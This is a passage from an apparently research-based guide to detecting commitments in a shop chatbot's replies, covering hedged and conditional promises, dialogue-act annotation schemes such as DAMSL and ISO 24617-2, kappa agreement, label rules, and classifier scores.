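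The model describes how committed a speaker sounds, not what the speaker owes. "We agree to refund you" doesn't sound eager, but in reply to a customer's demand it binds the shop as firmly as "We promise to refund you". "We hope to refund you" sounds more willing but gives the customer nothing to claim. Even "I guess we can refund you", at the bottom of the scale, is a reluctant yes if the customer has spent ten minutes arguing for the money.

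Counselling researchers later used graded strength for a different purpose, to predict what people would do. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor helps clients talk through their own reasons for changing a habit. In *Client commitment language during motivational interviewing predicts drug use outcomes* (2003), Amrhein and colleagues coded the strength of commitment language in videotaped interviews with 84 people who misused drugs, and followed them for a year. The strength followed different patterns in clients who stayed largely abstinent throughout, those who became so, and those who continued to struggle.

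Later results are less encouraging. In *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language*, Llanes, Amastae and colleagues (2025) scored 150 students' statements about cannabis from −5 to +5, with positive scores for statements that favoured using less or none. "I will probably quit" scored +2, and "There is no doubt about it; I will quit" scored +5. Two raters scored each statement, and a third settled disagreements. The strength of students' commitment language had almost no relationship with their cannabis use two months later, after adjusting for earlier use (r = 0.03, p = 0.57). This was not a strong test of counselling, because many of the students used little or no cannabis and the interviewers deliberately didn't steer them towards quitting.

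*Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes a study by Baer and colleagues of 54 counselling sessions with homeless adolescents. Commitment language was unrelated to later substance use, but adolescents who said they didn't want to change or couldn't change later abstained less. *Coding Client Language in Motivational Interviewing for HIV Medication Adherence* cites a meta-analysis that found no link between outcomes and "change talk", a wider category that also includes clients' reasons and needs.

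Even a scale that worked well for counselling clients might not work for chatbots. A client's words may reveal their motivation, but a refund depends mainly on a person or program at the shop arranging it. A single score would also hide differences in what the shop owes. "I'll try to refund you on Friday" and "I'll refund you around Friday" might both score +3, but the shop owes only an attempt under the first and the money itself under the second.

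A yes-or-no label loses information too, because it treats "I'll try" and "without fail" alike. The best compromise is to ask whether the shop owes the customer any action and, if so, to record separately what the hedge weakens. Llanes and colleagues' raters similarly gave each statement both a score and a category, such as desire, ability or commitment. Reviewers can then sort the flagged replies without treating a refund as partly owed. They also need to keep the strength of a commitment separate from the detector's confidence, which can be high for a weak promise or low for a strong one.

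### The parts of a conditional commitment

A promise to try is a little like a promise with unstated conditions. In one of D'Cruz and Kalef's examples, a piano teacher wants a student to promise three hours of practice a day. The student promises to try, because she could never list everything that would excuse her, such as a chemistry exam the next morning. Shops can usually state their conditions, and a detector can then extract them.

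*Empty Commitments* adopts a notation from Singh (1999) and from Fornara and Colombetti (2004), who developed it for software agents. A commitment is c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩, which adds a release (ρ) and a time window (δ) to the debtor, creditor, condition and action in Wei and colleagues' version. Suppose a chatbot writes "If the part isn't here by Monday, I'll refund the shipping":

| Element | Value | Where it comes from |
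|---|---|---|
| Debtor (x) | The shop | "I", since the chatbot speaks for the shop |
| Creditor (y) | The customer | The conversation |
| Condition (φ) | The part has not arrived by the end of Monday | The "if" clause |
| Action (α) | Refund the shipping charge | The main clause |
| Release (ρ) | The customer agrees to give up the refund | Not stated, but promises normally work this way |
| Time window (δ) | A reasonable time after Monday | Not stated |

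Monday is the deadline for the part to arrive, and the most likely mistake is to read it as the deadline for the refund. The shop can't know whether it owes a refund until the day is over. A program that scheduled the refund for Monday morning would pay too early, possibly to a customer whose part arrived that afternoon. If the part arrives on Tuesday, the shop still owes the refund, because the condition was met when Monday ended.

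Without the rest of the conversation, it is also unclear whether "here" means the shop's workshop or the customer's home. The reply doesn't specify who will check whether the part has come, though the customer would probably expect the shop to, at least if the part is coming to the workshop.

Conditions can also begin with words like "once" and "unless". "Once the part arrives, we'll fit it" implies that the part will arrive, so the customer may feel misled as well as disappointed if the shop never ordered it. "We'll refund you on Friday unless the part turns up" makes the refund the default, so the customer should get the money if nobody at the shop checks whether the part has come.

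### Who controls the condition

The condition may be something the customer does, as in "If you post the charger back, we'll refund you". Once the customer posts it, the shop has to pay. Such a reply can also be an offer that the customer accepts by acting, like the offer of a reward for using the smoke ball in *Carlill*. *Empty Commitments* separately counts promises that depend only on the user's next message, because the chatbot will run again when that message arrives.

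Some conditional replies are only advice. As with predictions, the difference depends on whether the speaker controls the outcome. A journal editor who tells a physicist "If you send us your paper, it will be in the next issue" is making a promise, but a colleague who says something similar is giving a tip. When a shop says "If you use a debit card, the money will show up sooner", that is also only a tip, because the shop doesn't control when the money arrives.

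In other cases the condition is an outside event, such as a late part or a lost parcel. The shop's promise is then a kind of insurance, and it is just as binding when the event is unlikely. Human labellers may discount such promises. *Requests and Commitments in Email are More Complex Than You Think*, by Lampert, Dale and Paris, reports that labellers tended not to mark instructions for unlikely events, such as leaving the building in a fire, as requests. It also reports that labellers agreed more often about commitments once they had guidance on conditional and indirect cases. Leaving out unlikely events may be sensible for a tool that fills in to-do lists. But a customer may buy an expensive camera because the shop has promised to replace it if it breaks within a year, and a detector should count that promise even though most cameras don't break.

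Finally, the condition may depend on the shop's own choice. "If we decide to make an exception, we'll refund you" promises the customer nothing, because the shop can decide not to make an exception. Lawyers call this an illusory promise. Marušić gives the similar example of a promise to wait for a partner unless one meets someone else, which would not be much of a commitment.

A promise can be binding even if its condition depends on the shop's own judgement. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer agreed to buy land on condition that his agent found tenants on terms he considered satisfactory. The seller argued that the developer had promised nothing, since he could always declare himself dissatisfied. The California Supreme Court disagreed, because the developer had to judge the leases in good faith. "If our technician finds a fault, we'll refund you" should be read the same way. The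 shop must inspect the part honestly and give a refund if there is a fault, so it can't avoid paying by never inspecting the part.

In "If you need anything, I'm here", the "if" clause indicates when the chatbot's help might be useful. It isn't really a condition, because the chatbot is "here" whether or not the customer needs anything. *Empty Commitments* excludes "I'm here if you need me" as a statement of availability. Lampert and colleagues similarly excluded pleasantries such as "Let me know if you have any questions", but asked labellers to check the whole message because they are sometimes real offers of help. Even then, some disagreements remained. A more specific sentence with the same structure can be a promise. To a customer whose boiler has just been repaired, "If it cuts out again tonight, our engineer is on call" means that someone will come if it does.

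### From "if" to "only if"

People often hear "if" as "if and only if". In an example from Blochowiak and Musolino (2022), someone says "If you wash my car, I will give you $10". Strictly, this leaves open what happens if the hearer doesn't wash the car, but most hearers would expect no money. Linguists call this inference conditional perfection. When a shop's chatbot writes "If you return the coat by Friday, we'll refund you", the customer may likewise conclude that the shop won't refund a return on Saturday.

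In *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, Evcen, Bale and Barner tested when people draw this conclusion. Participants watched videos in which Mary pressed three coloured buttons and heard an animal sound from each through headphones. Another character then asked her a question, and she always replied, "If you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking." Participants were more likely to infer that only the blue button played barking when Mary had been asked which button would play a dog sound than when she had been asked what the blue button would do. In another experiment, participants drew the inference more often when Mary knew about all the buttons than when she knew about only some.

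Earlier studies had mixed results. Farr (2011) found that the question made a difference, Grusdt and colleagues (2023) found a small and inconsistent effect, and Cariani and Rips (2023) found none in seven experiments. As Evcen and colleagues explain, Cariani and Rips used everyday situations, such as a student doing well on a test, where people can easily think of other causes. A refund policy is more like Mary's buttons, because there are few ways to get a refund and customers assume that the shop's chatbot knows them all. So "If you return the coat by Friday, we'll refund you" is likely to sound exclusive in reply to "How can I get my money back?" but less so in reply to "What if I bring it back on Thursday?" If the shop also gives refunds on Saturdays, the chatbot has misled the first customer about the shop's policy, which is a matter of commitment to truth.

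The inference doesn't oblige the shop to refuse a late refund. Seventy students at a British university, all native English speakers, judged stories about promises and threats. In one, Peter promises Claire, "If you lend me your comic book, then I'll lend you my computer game." In another, he threatens not to lend her the game if she doesn't lend him the comic. When Claire kept her comic, 86 per cent of those who answered said Peter was still allowed to lend her the game, and 89 per cent said he didn't have to. Nearly all the students who judged a different promise, about a bike and some homework, agreed that a speaker breaks it by withholding the reward after the hearer has done their part.

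More surprisingly, most people seem to hear a promise in Peter's threat. About 70 per cent said that Peter had to lend Claire the game if she lent her comic, and the answers did not differ significantly between the promise and the threat. However, five of the students who had read the threat objected that Peter had never promised to lend the game.

A chatbot can make a conditional promise in the form of a refusal. "If you don't return the charger, we won't refund you" suggests that the shop will pay once it has the charger. A detector that searches for promised actions would miss this, because the sentence mentions only what the shop won't do. The promise is less certain than an explicit one, since there may be other requirements, such as a receipt. "We'll refund you only if you return the charger" raises the same doubt. As Rohloff and Liu note, "only if" makes the exclusion part of the sentence's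 meaning, so the sentence rules out a refund without the charger. The customer still has to infer whether returning it is enough.

### When a reply is both hedged and conditional

Some hedges are worded as conditions. For example, "If all goes well, I'll refund you on Friday" doesn't specify an event that anyone could check. It is best read as "I should be able to refund you on Friday", so the shop has to pay unless something actually goes wrong.

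Other replies contain both a real condition and a hedge, such as "If the part isn't here by Monday, I'll try to refund the shipping." It is simplest to deal with the condition first. If the condition leaves the shop free to do nothing, there is no commitment, however firm the rest of the sentence sounds. Otherwise, the reader can assume the condition has been met and read the rest as an ordinary reply. If the part hasn't arrived by Monday, "I'll try to refund the shipping" commits the shop to a real attempt. In the table, the customer has asked for a refund or whatever else the reply concerns.

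| Reply | Condition depends on | Hedge weakens | Label | What the shop owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think I can promise you a refund on Friday." | No condition | The act | Unclear; send to a person | A definite answer, but no refund yet |
| "I should be able to refund you by Friday." | No condition | Ability | Commitment | The refund if it can pay, and a message if it can't |
| "I'll try to hold the coat until Friday." | No condition | Effort | Commitment | To hold the coat unless something outside its control prevents this |
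| "We'll refund about $40 around Tuesday." | No condition | Content | Commitment | Roughly that sum at roughly that time |
| "If you post the charger back, we'll refund you." | The customer | Nothing | Conditional commitment | The refund once the customer has posted it |
| "If you don't return the charger, we won't refund you." | The customer | Nothing | Possible implied commitment; send to a person | Probably the refund if the charger comes back, subject to any other requirements |
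| "If the part isn't here by Monday, I'll refund the shipping." | An outside event | Nothing | Conditional commitment | The shipping charge, within a reasonable time after Monday |
| "If the part isn't here by Monday, I'll try to refund the shipping." | An outside event | Effort | Conditional commitment | A real attempt after Monday, repeated if the first one fails for a reason that can be fixed |
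| "If our technician finds a fault, we should be able to refund you around Tuesday." | The shop's honest judgement | Ability and content | Conditional commitment | A fair inspection and, if there is a fault, a refund at about that time unless something prevents it |
| "If we decide to make an exception, we'll definitely refund you." | The shop's free choice | Nothing | No commitment | Nothing unless it decides to |
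| "If you need anything, I'm here." | No real condition | Nothing | No commitment | Nothing, unless the conversation turns it into a specific offer of help |

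## Writing label rules that people can agree on

If two careful labellers disagree about which replies contain commitments, a detector's precision and recall depend partly on whose labels the operator treats as correct.

Linguists struggled to agree on labels in the 1990s, when they began labelling large collections of conversations with dialogue acts. A dialogue act is what an utterance does in a conversation, such as asking, answering or promising. Commitments were among the hardest acts to label consistently.

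### The first DAMSL test

The DAMSL (Dialog Act Markup in Several Layers) scheme lets annotators give one utterance several labels, because a reply can answer a question and make a promise at the same time. Allen and Core (1997), in *Draft of DAMSL*, divide commitments into Offers, which bind the speaker only if the listener agrees, and Commits, which don't depend on agreement. They count even "Maybe I'll come to your party" as a weak Commit.

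In *Coding Dialogs with the DAMSL Annotation Scheme*, Core and Allen describe the first test of the scheme, from 1997. It used 604 utterances from eight conversations in which two people planned how to move goods by train. Three undergraduates and a graduate student labelled the utterances, with at least two of them working independently on each conversation. Beforehand, they practised on other conversations and compared their labels with model answers.

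| What the utterance does | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a statement | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Tries to influence what the listener does | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Commits the speaker to an action, or offers one | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Accepts or rejects what the other person said | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

Core and Allen apply a common standard, which requires κ above 0.67 for tentative conclusions and above 0.8 for reliable ones. Agreement on statements fell just short of the lower threshold, while agreement on commitments was far below it. The labellers marked no explicit performatives, so they had no phrases like "I promise" to guide them.

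Average agreement about commitments was 88 per cent, but 87 per cent would be expected by chance. The κ statistic corrects for chance agreement and is defined as (PA − PE) / (1 − PE), where PA is observed agreement and PE is chance agreement. For commitments, the averages in the table give (0.88 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.08.

Core and Allen's figure is 0.15 because they calculated κ for each conversation and then averaged the results, giving longer conversations more weight. This average can differ from the κ calculated from average observed and chance agreement. Suppose two conversations are equally long. In the first, observed agreement is 0.96 and chance agreement is 0.94, so κ is 0.33. In the second, both are 0.80, so κ is 0. The average κ is 0.17, but average observed and chance agreement are 0.88 and 0.87, the same as the published averages, which give a κ of only 0.08. Rounding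 also matters when chance agreement is this high, since the published averages are compatible with any κ from 0 to about 0.15.

The same averages show roughly how little the labellers agreed. Chance agreement of 0.87 implies that each labeller marked about 7 in every 100 utterances as commitments or offers. They gave different labels to 12 in every 100, so they both marked only about 1 in every 100. If one labeller's marks were taken as correct, the other labeller would have a precision and recall of about 14 per cent, so a detector with that score might have been no worse than a person.

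Core's *Addendum to Coding Dialogs with the DAMSL Annotation Scheme* pools all eight conversations to calculate κ, which gives a better estimate of chance agreement. The pooled κ for commitments was not statistically significant, so the labellers may have agreed only by chance. Core notes that commitments were not especially rare, and attributes the result to the manual's guidance on offers and commits.

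### The trouble with "okay"

Much of the disagreement came from short replies. In one of Core and Allen's examples, a speaker proposes taking the train through Corning, the other replies "okay", and the first continues "and on to Elmira". The "okay" might accept the route, or it might only show that the listener is following. If it accepts the route, it is also a Commit and part of the planning task. If it only shows understanding, it commits the listener to nothing and only keeps the conversation going, so one doubtful choice changed three labels. Listening to the recordings sometimes helped, but Core and Allen admit that labellers would often have needed to read the speaker's mind.

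They considered adding labels for ambiguous replies but feared that more options would cause more disagreement. Their alternative was to count "okay" as an acceptance unless the person who said it later rejects or questions the proposal. This works for finished transcripts, but a detector that has to act before the next message can't use it.

The problem should be smaller in a text chat, because a chatbot normally answers a complete message, whereas people on the telephone say "okay" while the other person is still explaining something. Replies such as "Noted" can still be ambiguous. A customer who writes "I need the coat held until Friday" and receives "Noted" would probably expect to find the coat there, so it makes sense to treat that reply as an acceptance too.

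Allen and Core's manual also counts "okay" as a Commit when the speaker acts at once, which creates a different difficulty. If someone asks for the time and hears "okay, three o'clock", the "okay" is a Commit even though nothing remains to be done. Applied to a support bot, this rule would label many ordinary answers as promises.

### What better guidance achieved

Later work on email suggests that better instructions can make a large difference. Lampert and colleagues define a commitment as an offer or promise of future action by a specified person or group, who need not be the sender. As a rough test, labellers could ask whether the action might belong on that person's task list or calendar.

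Three people labelled messages from employees of Enron, an American energy company, in two experiments. In the first, they labelled 310 sentences using guidelines much like those of earlier researchers. In the second, they labelled 750 sentences with more explicit guidance on conditional and indirect cases. Agreement (κ) rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for commitments, but only from 0.78 to 0.80 for requests.

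The guidance is a more likely explanation for the improvement than easier sentences, which would probably have raised agreement about requests as well. Promises also needed the guidance, since people often make them indirectly or attach conditions to them. Easier sentences may still account for some of the improvement, because Lampert and colleagues used a new sample of messages each time.

In a third experiment, labellers decided only whether each of 100 whole messages contained a commitment, and κ was 0.78. κ was higher partly because they no longer had to agree on which sentence contained the commitment.

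### Cases that still divide labellers

Lampert and colleagues list eight kinds of difficult case. Some concern only requests, but requests and commitments can both be hard to locate in the text. If a chatbot writes "Friday won't be a problem. We'll send the refund then", the second sentence is clearly a promise, but labellers may disagree about whether the first is an indirect promise or just background. Lampert and colleagues tell labellers to mark every sentence that expresses the commitment, even if they mark the same commitment twice. That is sensible for highlighting text, but a program that creates a task for each marked sentence might pay the customer two refunds. Labellers should mark both sentences and link them to a single commitment.

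Labelers kept disagreeing about pleasantries such as "Let me know if you have any questions" despite guidance, so Lampert and colleagues gave pleasantries their own label to measure the disagreement. They also concluded that a tool should adapt to its users' habits. A shop can use a stricter definition of a commitment that excludes pleasantries, because nobody needs to track "I'm always happy to help".

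Reported promises are also hard to label because only some still bind the person who made them. Lampert and colleagues could find no reliable way to tell which ones do and left the decision to each labeller. Labelling a support bot's replies is easier because, as with quoted promises, labellers mainly need to know whose promise it was. They should count "Our returns team said they'd refund your shipping" as an existing commitment by the shop, so that the shop does not record a second refund.

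Searle held that nobody can promise another person's act, but Lampert and colleagues deliberately include third-party commitments. In one email, the sender tells the recipient that an assistant will send an updated biography. Labeling this as a commitment is practical because the recipient expects the biography whoever sends it. If the assistant also receives the email, the sentence is a request as well as a commitment. A shop that writes "Our engineer will call you tomorrow" also makes a commitment, because the engineer works for the shop.

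It can be unclear whether someone who announces a meeting has promised to attend. Lampert and colleagues treat the announcement as a request to the recipient, but judge the sender's own commitment from context. When the sender is a shop, the context usually makes the commitment clear. If a shop's chatbot writes "Your fitting is at three on Thursday", the customer will expect someone from the shop to be there.

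The task-list test fails for promises not to do something. Lampert and colleagues notice this for requests, since "please don't forward this" creates an obligation but gives the recipient nothing to add to a list. A labeller who relied on the test would likewise miss the promise "We won't charge you again", although breaking it would cost the customer money.

Lampert and colleagues conclude that there is no objective gold standard for testing a commitment detector, and suggest testing it with real users and their mailboxes. Their conclusion seems right for email in general, where different people want to track different things. A shop has a narrower purpose and can choose a definition to suit it, though its labellers must still show they can apply the definition consistently.

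### Different definitions in different corpora

Existing corpora offer thousands of labelled utterances, but their labels don't record whether an utterance makes a binding commitment. *Switchboard SWBD-DAMSL Shallow-Discourse-Function Annotation* (Jurafsky, Shriberg and Biasca, 1997) describes how eight linguistics students labelled 1,155 telephone conversations from the Switchboard corpus, using an adapted version of DAMSL. Average agreement between pairs of labellers was κ = 0.80.

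That figure is almost no evidence of how well the labellers agreed on commitments. Jurafsky and colleagues wanted to improve speech recognition, which needed enough examples of each label, so they merged offers, options and commits into one class. Even the merged class contained only 109 of 197,489 utterances, or about one in 1,800. The labellers could have disagreed about all of them without noticeably changing the overall κ. Explicit performatives were even rarer. The manual describes them all as forms of "I bet you", "I wish you" or "I recommend", and none of its examples is a promise.

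For the merged class, Jurafsky and colleagues narrow DAMSL's definition by counting a commitment only if it involves the other person. They exclude "I'm going to try out for crew next season" because the speaker is only discussing plans. But the class includes "Let me turn off my stereo here", because the speaker is politely giving the listener a chance to object. By that standard, a chatbot makes an offer whenever it writes "Let me check that for you", even if the result appears in the next line.

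Consistent labels can still be wrong for a given purpose. Under their rule for "yeah", labellers could mark it as agreement only if the speaker added something that showed agreement. Two people can easily apply this rule the same way, but a shop that used it for "sure" or "okay" would miss some promises made with only that word.

Almost every unit in the Switchboard corpus has only one label, but *Issues in the addition of ISO standard annotations to the Switchboard corpus* (Bunt, Fang and colleagues, 2015) reports that 62 per cent of the units have two or more functions. In a shop's chat, "Yes, we'll refund you" answers a question and makes a promise. If a labeller can give it only one label and chooses "answer", a detector trained on that label will learn that the sentence is not a commitment.

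*DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017) uses a much broader class. It contains 13,118 written dialogues from websites for learners of English, and three experts sorted every utterance into four classes: inform, questions, directives and commissives. Commissives make up 9.4 per cent of the utterances, about 170 times the share in Switchboard. One reason is that people in textbook dialogues often make plans or ask for things, whereas the Switchboard callers mostly exchanged opinions and experiences. The other is that *DailyDialog* counts offers, as well as acceptances and refusals of requests and suggestions. A detector trained on its labels might therefore flag "No, we can't refund you".

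The experts agreed on 78.9 per cent of labels. If this is the raw share of matching labels across the four classes, κ is about 0.69. Li and colleagues don't report agreement on commissives separately, so it is unclear whether the experts found them harder to label than questions, which are usually easy to recognise.

### How the ISO standard divides commitments

The international standard for dialogue acts, ISO 24617-2, makes finer distinctions. In the draft from ISO (2010), a promise is unconditional, whereas an offer commits the speaker only if the other person accepts it. Accepting a request or suggestion is also a commissive act, because it commits the speaker to do what the other person asked. Accepting an offer is a directive, because it gets the other person to act. If a chatbot offers to hold a coat and the customer writes "Yes, please", that reply makes the shop's offer a firm commitment.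 A detector run only on the chatbot's messages would miss this commitment.

The draft also classes declining a request as commissive, on the view that it commits the speaker to not doing the action. This makes the classes symmetrical but doesn't suit a shop, because if the shop refuses a refund and later pays it, the customer can't complain of a broken promise. Searle's condition that the hearer must want the promised act excludes such refusals but still covers "We won't charge you again".

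The draft standard (the current edition is ISO 2020) lets labellers add qualifiers to these acts. It marks "I may call you later today" as uncertain and "I will definitely call you tomorrow" as certain. Its "conditional" qualifier applies when the speaker does not assume that the person who is to act is able and willing to do so, as in "Can you pass me the salt?" It does not clearly cover "If the part isn't here by Monday, I'll refund the shipping". Allen and Core provisionally labelled a similar sentence, "I'll be there if the package arrives on time", a Commit, but noted that it didn't seem to belong with promises. A shop's labellers therefore need a separate field for the condition.

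The *Annotation guidelines* for DIT++, a related scheme, are more helpful on implied promises. They advise against labelling a function that follows logically from another label, since a program can add it automatically, but they advise labelling one that depends on the context, because it can't be recovered from the other labels. Under the second rule, labellers would mark a promise in "That won't be a problem" when the customer has just asked the shop to hold a price.

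In *The Annotation of the Switchboard Corpus with the New ISO Standard*, Fang, Cao and colleagues converted most of the Switchboard labels to the ISO scheme and counted 71 offers and 41 promises among 223,606 utterances. Defining commissives to also include accepted and declined requests and suggestions adds another 168, which more than doubles the total.

Most of the conversion was automatic, but three postgraduates had to relabel acceptances, rejections and a few other types by hand. In a trial, their agreement was 0.69 on an adjusted version of κ. Fang and colleagues chose this version because labellers often favoured a single label. The adjusted figure is (k × PA − 1) / (k − 1), where k is the number of possible labels and PA is the proportion of cases on which labellers agreed. It assumes that labellers guessing at random would choose every label equally often, so it gives higher values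 than ordinary κ when one label is rare. For the DAMSL commitment labels, with two options and 88 per cent agreement, it would give 0.76 instead of 0.15. An operator should therefore check which version of κ was used for any figure it relies on.

The table applies the four schemes to replies from a shop's chatbot. In every row but the first, the customer has written "Please hold the coat until Friday".

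| Reply | DAMSL | Switchboard | DailyDialog | ISO 24617-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall I hold the coat for you?" (The customer has only asked about its price.) | Offer | Offers, options and commits | Commissive | Offer |
| "Okay." | Commit, and an acceptance | Acceptance, which is not in the merged class | Commissive | Accepted request, a commissive |
| "No, we can't." | Rejection, not a Commit | Rejection, which is not in the merged class | Commissive | Declined request, a commissive |

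An operator could not simply combine these corpora to train or test a detector, because "Okay" would count as a commitment in three of them and "No, we can't" in two.

### A short set of label rules

The rules below are for a shop's support bot and would need changes for other uses. Two people who did not write them should independently apply them to the same replies. The operator should calculate κ for the commitment label alone, and count the replies that both people marked and the replies that only one marked. After revising the rules, the operator should test them on new replies, because the labellers will remember the ones they discussed. Labellers following a strict protocol for model replies have reached a κ of 0.94, so high agreement is possible.

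1. **Read the conversation before labelling a reply.** If the customer has asked the shop to do something, count "okay", "sure" or "noted" as an acceptance unless the shop goes on to refuse or question the request. This prevents the main disagreement in the DAMSL test.
2. **Count only what remains to be done when the reply ends.** Otherwise, some labellers will follow Allen and Core and mark "okay, three o'clock" as a commitment, while others will see only an answer.
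3. **Decide about commitment separately from every other label.** Labellers then don't have to choose between "answer" and "promise" for "Yes, we'll refund you", as they would under Switchboard's rule of one label per unit.
4. **Label promises, offers and acceptances separately, and exclude refusals.** Count a promise not to act if the customer wants the shop to refrain. This settles the conflict between DAMSL and DailyDialog over "No, we can't", and prevents the task-list test from excluding "We won't charge you again".
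5. **Record who has to act.** Include the shop's staff and anyone it has undertaken to arrange, but not independent parties such as the customer's bank. Mark a reported promise as an existing commitment if the shop made it. Lampert and colleagues left reported promises to each labeller's judgement, which allows two labellers to decide differently.
6. **Mark every sentence that expresses the commitment, and link them all to one entry.** Labellers then don't have to choose between a hint and the plain promise that follows it.
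7. **Ignore general offers of help unless they name an action or answer a specific problem.** This narrows the disagreement over pleasantries, although it won't remove it.
8. **Put conditions and hedges in their own fields.** Mark a commitment if the shop would owe the customer any action once the condition is met. The first email experiment, in which κ was only 0.54, shows what can happen when labellers have to decide for themselves whether an "if" rules out a promise.
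9. **Allow "unclear", but require a reason.** Core and Allen feared that labels for ambiguity would add to the disagreement, and a bare "unclear" could become an easy way out. A written reason shows whether the rule needs changing or the reply really has two reasonable readings.

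## Choosing a classifier and reading its score

Once two people can apply the label rules consistently, an operator can use their labels to test or train a classifier. The classifier may search for cue words, learn from the labelled replies, or be a general language model that follows written instructions. Any of these can score well on conversations as a whole and still miss most of the promises in them.

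### From cue words to prompted models

The simplest detector searches for phrases such as "I'll" and "we will". It takes very little compute, and a reviewer can always see why it flagged a reply. But it flags "I'll now explain how refunds work", which promises nothing beyond the reply itself, and it misses commitments such as "That won't be a problem".

Statistical taggers learn such cues from examples. Stolcke, Ries and colleagues, in *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* (2000), built one for the Switchboard telephone conversations, using 42 dialogue-act labels. For each label, the tagger has a model of which words tend to follow one another. It can learn, for example, that 92.4 per cent of "uh-huh"s only show that the listener is following. Another model covers which labels tend to follow one another. A "yes" answer, for instance, comes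 straight after 30 per cent of yes-or-no questions. The tagger combines the two models using Bayes' rule:

P(labels | words) ∝ P(labels) × P(words | labels)

A sequence of labels is therefore probable if such sequences are common and if utterances with those labels tend to contain the words that people actually said. The tagger gives each utterance its most probable label. Its accuracy rose as it used more information:

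| Information used | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The words alone | 54.3 |
| Also how common each label is | 68.2 |
| Also the previous label | 70.6 |
| Also the label before that | 71.0 |

Calling every utterance a statement would have scored 35 per cent, and human labellers agreed with each other 84 per cent of the time.

Most of the improvement came from using the frequency of each label, which probably made the tagger worse at finding commitments. Statements make up 36 per cent of Switchboard, while the class that includes commitments, "offers, options and commits", makes up about 0.1 per cent. Ignoring the neighbouring labels, the tagger assigns this class over "statement" only if the words are at least 360 times as likely in a commitment as in a statement. This rule gets the most labels right overall, but an operator looking for promises would do better to accept more false alarms and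 flag every reply with, for example, at least a 10 per cent chance of containing one.

The tagger also read each whole conversation before labelling any of it, which a live detector can't do. But Stolcke and colleagues note that their method works with only the earlier utterances too.

Neural networks later improved on these results. *Challenges of Analysing Speech Acts in Organisational Communication* (2025), by Grattan, Fried and Jönsson, reports that by 2020 one had reached 85 per cent on Switchboard, about the level of human agreement. Developers now often take a network that has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text and fine-tune it, or adjust it, with labelled examples. Such a network can treat "we'll hold it" and "we'll keep it aside for you" alike even if the labelled examples included only one of them.

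A prompted language model doesn't need this extra training. The operator gives it the label rules and the conversation, then asks for a label. If the prompt includes the customer's request, the model can use it to interpret "That won't be a problem". To change a rule, the operator only needs to write a new prompt, whereas a trained classifier would need new labels.

### What overall accuracy hides

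A tagger that never used the label for offers, options and commits would miss every promise, yet its accuracy would barely change. The class makes up only 0.1 per cent of Switchboard, so accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, for example from 71.0 to 70.9 per cent.

The test set is also too small to show how well a tagger finds commitments. At the rounded rate of 0.1 per cent, its roughly 4,000 utterances should include about four commitments, but there may be only about two, judging by the 109 that Jurafsky and colleagues counted in the whole corpus. A tagger that found three out of four would have a measured recall of 75 per cent, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. Estimating recall to within ten percentage points takes about 100 commitments, and finding that many at Switchboard's whole-corpus rate would mean labelling about 180,000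 utterances.

An operator should therefore ask for the score on commitments alone. Researchers often report this as F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 75 per cent has an F1 of 0.60. The score is low if either precision or recall is low, but it doesn't show which one. An F1 of 0.64 could belong to a detector that finds 89 per cent of promises but is wrong about half the replies it flags, or to one that is right about 89 per cent of its flags but misses half the promises. A shop whose staff check flagged replies could use the first detector, but the second would leave half the shop's promises untracked.

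### Scores for commissives alone

*Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (Vasselli, Kardinata and colleagues, 2025) prompted GPT-4o to label conversations from DailyDialog, a corpus of dialogues for learners of English. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.92 for statements of information and 0.94 for questions, but 0.63 for directives and 0.64 for commissives. Statements and questions made up 87.9 per cent of the turns, so an average weighted by class size would be about 0.9 and would hide the low scores for the other two classes.

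Some of GPT-4o's errors on commissives may be disagreements with DailyDialog's definition, which includes refusals. The model did better with 15 labels that Vasselli and colleagues designed and explained with definitions and examples. On 105 turns, its κ was 0.82 with one human labeller and 0.77 with another, and the two labellers' κ with each other was 0.84. This suggests that a shop should give a model the shop's own label rules, although the κ values don't show how well the model would apply a rule about commitments.

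In *INTERROLANG*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a smaller network on 1,000 DailyDialog conversations and reported an F1 of 0.69 across the four classes. The unweighted average of GPT-4o's four scores is 0.78, but the comparison is loose because the two models labelled different conversations and the 0.69 may be a different kind of average.

Newer models have high general scores, but these are even less informative about promises. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *DIGITAL COACH*, used GPT-5.4 to label sessions in which experts taught people to use software. The model's F1 on dialogue acts was 0.85, but the label set has no class for commitments, so even a perfect tagger would have to give a coach's "I'll send you the file tonight" some other label.

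Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, do include commissives. They prompted gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to label the speech acts in online discussions so that they could predict when the discussions would turn hostile. They asked it to label what a listener would think the speaker meant, including indirect meanings. One of the researchers labelled 85 sentences by hand. The model's agreement with these labels was κ = 0.88 over five broad classes but only 0.53 over 51 fine ones, such as "disagreeing" and "criticising".

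The 0.88 agreement score is weak evidence that the model can detect commissives. If chance agreement was around 0.4, the score corresponds to about six disagreements in 85 sentences. People arguing on Reddit or Wikipedia probably don't promise each other much, so the model could have missed every commissive and still scored this well. The researcher also used the model's own prompt as a guide, which may have raised agreement. The lower figure suggests that models are less reliable when classes are close in meaning, which matters to a shop that wants to label promises, offers and acceptances separately.

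Grattan and colleagues report a full set of scores for commissives, and the scores are poor. To study how Swedish companies write about an information security standard, they used a compressed version of Llama 3 to label about 138,000 passages from company websites as assertive, commissive or other. They then fine-tuned a smaller network on these labels and tested it on 5,000 sentences with human labels, 665 of them commissive.

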